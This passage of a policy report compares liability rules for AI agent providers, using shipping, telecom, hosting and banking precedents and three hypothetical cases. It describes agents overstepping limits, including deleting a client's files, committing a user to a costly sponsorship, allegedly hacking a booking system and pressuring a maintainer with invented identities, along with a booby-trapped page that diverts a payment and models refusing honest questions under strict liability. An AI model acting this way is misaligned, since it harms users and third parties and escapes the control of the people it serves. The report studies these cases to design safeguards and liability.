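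Evasion also makes the screen less efficient. If half the malicious customers in the first example moved to open models, the full screen would catch 450 malicious tasks and still flag about 50,000 honest ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Some criminals would stay with commercial services because running a capable agent on their own takes money and skill, and the best open models are some months behind. The agency also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

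### Costs in the older regimes

Shipping, telephone, internet and payment law each settled on a different amount of checking, and each regime recorded its costs and mistakes differently.

| Regime | What the business checks | Cost | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | The sender's declaration, plus physical screening of cargo on passenger planes | About $178 million a year for the certified air cargo programme, by the TSA's forecast | New senders could not use passenger planes until they were in the database |
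| Telephone | Who the customer is and how it uses its numbers, without listening to calls | No overall figure, but a proposed fine of $2,500 per illegal call in one case | More than 1,400 removals from the FCC's database since January 2025, each affecting all of a provider's customers |
| Internet hosting | Complaints, with no general duty to search | Low for hosts that receive few notices, high for those that receive huge numbers | Nearly 30% of sampled automated takedown requests were of questionable validity |
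| Banks and payment firms | Identity, purpose and transactions | $15 on average to check a new customer at 11 banks, and up to $17,773 for each suspicious activity report | Banks refused or dropped whole groups of lawful customers |

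## Which liability rule fits which kind of harm?

Most of the shipping, telephone, internet and payment rules deal with harm that customers cause through a business. An agent can also cause harm that its customer never wanted, so a rule that works for forged invoices may not help someone whose files an agent deleted. Five rules cover most of the options between treating a provider as a neutral carrier and holding it fully responsible, and they assign the losses in cases A, B and C differently.

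### Five rules

Under full carrier protection, the law treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act. The provider is not liable for those acts, even after a warning. It is liable only for failures in running the service, such as leaking a customer's passwords.

Protection until notice also shields the provider from liability at first. But once someone reports a particular account, payee or web page, the provider must act promptly or be liable for later harm from that source.

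The reliance rule, borrowed from hazardous cargo law, lets the provider believe what a customer says about itself and its task. If the provider knows of facts that contradict the customer, or a reasonable provider would have noticed them, it must stop and ask. If it doesn't, it is liable for any harm that asking would have prevented.

Scaled customer checks require the provider to find out more about a customer as the task becomes more dangerous. Sending one letter might require only an email address, a bulk mailing might require a business registration, and testing a hospital's computer security would require the hospital's written permission. A provider that makes the required checks is not liable, but one that skips a check is liable for harm by any customer the check would have stopped.

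The employee rule makes the provider liable for wrongs the agent commits in the course of a task, as if an employee had committed them. The provider is liable even if it took care itself, but not if a human who did the same thing would have been blameless.

### Who pays in the three cases

Suppose 600 of the 5,000 firms in case A each pay the forged $380 invoice, for a total loss of $228,000. The table shows who bears the loss under each rule, assuming nobody can find the fraudster in case A or the thief in case C.

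| Rule | Case A: forged invoices | Case B: deleted files | Case C: diverted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full carrier protection | The firms that paid | The software company, under its contract with the owner | The customer |
| Protection until notice | The firms that paid | The software company | The first victim, then the provider if it ignores the report |
| Reliance rule | The provider, if it missed an obvious warning sign | The software company, unless the files were plainly someone else's | The provider, if the payee did not match the bill |
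| Scaled customer checks | The provider, if it skipped a check, and otherwise the firms | The software company | The customer |
| Employee rule | The provider, if a typist would have recognised the fraud | The provider, if a careful technician would have asked first | The provider |

Notice comes too late in case A because the agent has sent all its letters before the first bookkeeper grows suspicious. A website, by contrast, can take down a page after a complaint. A notice rule would lead the provider to close reported accounts faster, but this would mainly protect the firms on the fraudster's next list, and some honest customers would lose their accounts over mistaken complaints.

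The reliance rule takes effect earlier, because a customer who said he expected to send 20 invoices a month and then sends 5,000 has contradicted himself. Providers would pause sending for review after such jumps, so a charity writing to all its members for the first time would have to wait. Scaled checks would be hardest on clubs and sole traders without registration papers, and would still let through a fraudster with a registered company.

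Under the employee rule, the outcome in case A depends on what the fraudster told the agent. If he wrote that nobody had ordered the toner, any typist would have known it was fraud, and the provider would owe the $228,000. If he uploaded false order records, they would have fooled an honest typist too, and the provider would owe nothing.

In case B the software company had promised to keep the files, so the owner can claim against it under every rule. That claim is enough if the company has the money and the contract doesn't cap damages. Four of the rules give the provider little reason to change anything. The employee rule gives it a reason, because a careful technician told to cut a storage bill would be unlikely to delete a client's files without asking. Under that rule, providers would add a confirmation step or keep deleted files for 30 days. Customers would pay slightly more and could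 no longer leave an agent to tidy up overnight.

Notice is more useful in case C, because one booby-trapped page can harm many customers and the provider can block it after the first report. Checking customers doesn't help, because the thief is not a customer. Under the employee rule, the provider would have to refund the customer and would probably require customers to approve every new payee. That would be a nuisance for most people and a real loss for someone who wanted bills paid during a hospital stay.

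The reliance rule and scaled checks therefore suit harm that a customer intends. Cases B and C need a rule about the agent's own conduct, and scholars disagree about whether it should be the employee rule.

### What the victims could claim today

The provider in case A could cite the Supreme Court's decisions in favor of Cox and Twitter, which protected general-purpose services that some users had misused. Those decisions would probably defeat a claim that the provider aided the fraud, unless it knew about the scheme and did something to help. But the Court was interpreting federal copyright and terrorism law, and a state court could take a different view of aiding a fraud. The facts also differ, because the agent wrote the invoices itself, whereas Twitter spread messages that ISIS had written.

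The 5,000 firms might sue for negligence instead, but American courts generally don't let people recover a purely financial loss from a careless stranger, as the Yale legal scholar Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had prepared carelessly, and New York's highest court refused its negligence claim. The firms that paid for toner also lost only money, and they never dealt with the provider.

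The Cox and Twitter decisions offer little guidance on case B because they concern responsibility for somebody else's wrong, and here the customer gave a lawful instruction. The owner's complaint is that the provider was careless with its own software. To win, the owner would have to prove that carelessness, and might also have to persuade the court that deleted files count as damaged property, a point on which American courts have disagreed.

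### Ball's case for protecting suppliers

In his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball made the broadest argument for something like carrier protection. He argues that for railways, telecommunications, electricity and the internet, the United States set federal standards and removed or sharply limited suppliers' liability for what users did with the technology. If AI models come to support most of the economy, no developer could carry the risk of everything its customers do.

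Ball's main example is a start-up that builds a sales agent on another company's model. A struggling business buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and the agent defames competitors. The competitors could sue the business, the start-up or the model developer, and Ball expects them to pursue whichever has the most money, probably the developer. At trial, the developer's witnesses would have to admit that they can't predict exactly what the model will say, and that the company had published warnings about such risks. Jurors could easily conclude that the harm was foreseeable.

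Ball wants only limited immunity for AI developers. He would hold a developer liable if its model escaped from an internal test and scammed people, just as a power company is liable when it neglects its lines and they damage a house. He would protect developers from some lawsuits only if they opted in to certification by private bodies, which would compete under government supervision. Other developers would stay under ordinary tort law.

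His history is about misuse, so it is a weaker guide to case B, where the customer misused nothing. In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* (2024), Ball proposed treating agents as tools whose users are liable for what they do, unless an agent "wildly violates" the scope of its job. His extreme example is an agent told to book a flight that arranges to kidnap the son of an airline's chief executive. Deleting old files to save money isn't wild in that sense, so the software company would probably pay. Ball would let courts settle unclear cases one at a time, since they have spent centuries working out how far an employee may stray from a task. That is a good answer, but it relies on the same courts that he later thought unsuited to making AI policy.

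Courts can also limit liability without a statute. As Ramakrishnan notes, judges sometimes rule that a whole class of business owes no duty. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. A similar ruling could protect model developers from most claims about ordinary misuse.

### Borrowing from the law of agency

Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, employers are liable for their employees' wrongs because they control how the work is done. Kolt warns that copying this rule would reward companies for controlling their AI less, since that could reduce their liability.

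He would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A company that has seen the safety tests and can change the agent's design is well placed to prevent harm, which in case C points to the provider. Kolt also suggests a counterpart to the rule that employers are liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising someone. That could make the software company in case B liable, because it gave a general-purpose agent a login that could delete everything.

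Considering a company's resources when assigning liability encourages the lawsuits against the richest defendant that Ball fears. Kolt justifies it partly by arguing that a rich company could have spent more on prevention. Agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm, but Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Without the limit, a provider could owe money for accidents that nobody could have guarded against.

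Ramakrishnan objects to the employee rule for different reasons. An employer isn't liable for what an employee does entirely outside the job, so if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, the rule might make nobody liable. The rule could also lead developers to choose the wrong safeguard. A developer worried about cyberattacks might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or might verify the identity of everyone who gets access to the model's hacking abilities. The employee rule favours training, even if verification would prevent more attacks, because a model that behaves reasonably creates no liability. Supporters could close the gap in the party supplies case by keeping ordinary negligence alongside the employee rule, but Ramakrishnan thinks the distorted incentive would remain.

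Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look to software design for remedies. Agents mostly act through APIs, the fixed sets of commands that other companies' software accepts. A cloud company could let an agent list files through its API but require a person to confirm any deletion. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in loyalty to the user, a duty they find missing from current computer science, and to have agents explain a step early enough for the user to stop it.

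Design alone doesn't compensate anyone when it fails or require providers to choose the safer version. An interface also can't catch every wrong. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, and an API can't detect that a polite message comes from a person who doesn't exist. Still, Desai and Riedl have a point that software can make some wrongs impossible, which no employment contract can do. Liability would give providers a reason to build in those limits.

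### Carelessness and defects

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers. In one of his examples, which is close to case A, a model that makes mass email faster also helps a criminal spread malicious software to more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply for making this possible, as it would under strict liability.

Strict liability would also make models less useful. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused dosage information would have its model refuse many honest questions. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise AI to make up for the benefits developers aren't paid for. Ramakrishnan answers that even a generously subsidised developer would lose money on each risky answer, so its model would still refuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and he doubts that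 governments could run one.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. The first would give developers a duty, covering financial loss, to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. If an agent told to keep an online shop profitable decided by itself to defraud a buyer, the buyer could recover from a careless developer. In case A, the duty would apply most clearly if the agent knew that the invoices were false. He doesn't want to make everyone who teaches or equips a future fraudster liable.

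The second change would let a victim take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model has plainly malfunctioned. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a case from Australia that would qualify. A man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place could use the hack itself as evidence of carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, compares this to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The customer in case C could use the same reasoning. The owner in case B would have a harder time, because a provider could argue that deleting unused files was a sensible reading of the instruction.

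If the malfunction rule didn't apply, a court would have to decide what care was reasonable. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, lists the usual considerations as how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome a precaution would have been. In an invented example, one bulk deletion in 10,000 destroys a stranger's data, at an average loss of $20,000, so the expected loss is $2 per deletion. Having a person confirm each deletion takes 20 seconds, which costs 17 cents at $30 an hour, so a provider that left out this step would look careless.

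Real cases rarely have such clear numbers. Fathom objects that judges and jurors without technical training set the standard, often years after the developer made its choices, and it wants experts to write and update standards in advance. Ramakrishnan argues that liability may also discourage research that everyone else depends on, because a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence against itself. For that reason he also wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

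Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more confident that existing law is adequate. He compares the difficulty of proving that an AI caused a loss to the same difficulty in medical malpractice, where courts already decide cases without knowing whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. He also proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law makes a manufacturer liable for such defects even if it took all possible care, so under his proposal the owner in case B could win by showing that the developer had trained its model on too few examples of careful file management.

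The comparison with manufacturing is awkward because a manufacturing defect is normally a departure from the design, like one cracked bottle in a batch of good ones, while every copy of a model has the same faults. Herbosch accepts that the traditional categories don't fit AI neatly. His proposal puts the loss on the company that chose the data, but the parties would need experts to argue about how much data was enough.

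### Yao's Reasonable Agent

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) starts with a real mishap. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means. A client generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so the loss should fall on the company that let the agent make such a commitment without asking. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts.

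To meet Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent would have to ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences. It would also have to show how certain it is and where its information comes from, and check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The company would have to keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. A court could use the log to find where the agent left the authorised task, and could hold a missing log against the company.

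In case B, the log would show a lawful instruction, a connected but unapproved step and no confirmation, so the provider would probably bear much of the loss. In case C, a confirmation that displayed the new payee might have stopped the theft. The log would help the firms less in case A, where it would mainly prove the fraudster's guilt.

Yao acknowledges that people may learn to click "yes" without reading, and a provider could then use the click to shift the loss to the customer. Yao would therefore reserve confirmations for high-risk steps and refuse to treat one general permission as consent to everything that follows. Nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or on real users. The comparison with contractors also has a gap, because a human contractor who causes harm can be sued, but an agent owns nothing. Yao therefore has to add a separate reason for making the company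 pay, which is that it built an agent able to take the step without asking.

### What lawmakers have done

The European Union has adopted strict liability for defective software. Its new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

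The directive wouldn't help in any of the three cases, however. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the firms in case A and the owner in case B. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data that isn't used for work, but not money sent to the wrong account, as in case C. If the agent in case B had deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove carelessness in other cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for such a law to recent incidents with AI agents. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the case for a new attempt.

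California has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let injured people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

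The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, fits case B best. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The owner of the deleted files is a third party, and nobody intended the deletion. The draft would be less help to the firms in case A, because the fraudster intended what the agent did, or to the customer in case C, who isn't a third party.

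Some states have considered protecting careful companies. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers an advantage in injury lawsuits, much as Ball proposed, but it did not pass that year. Texas law protects a company that finds its own violation while following a recognised risk framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue under that law, so the protection doesn't affect a victim's negligence claim.

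A certificate that did block such claims could leave the owner in case B worse off. If the certifier hadn't required agents to ask before deleting files, the owner could sue only the software company.
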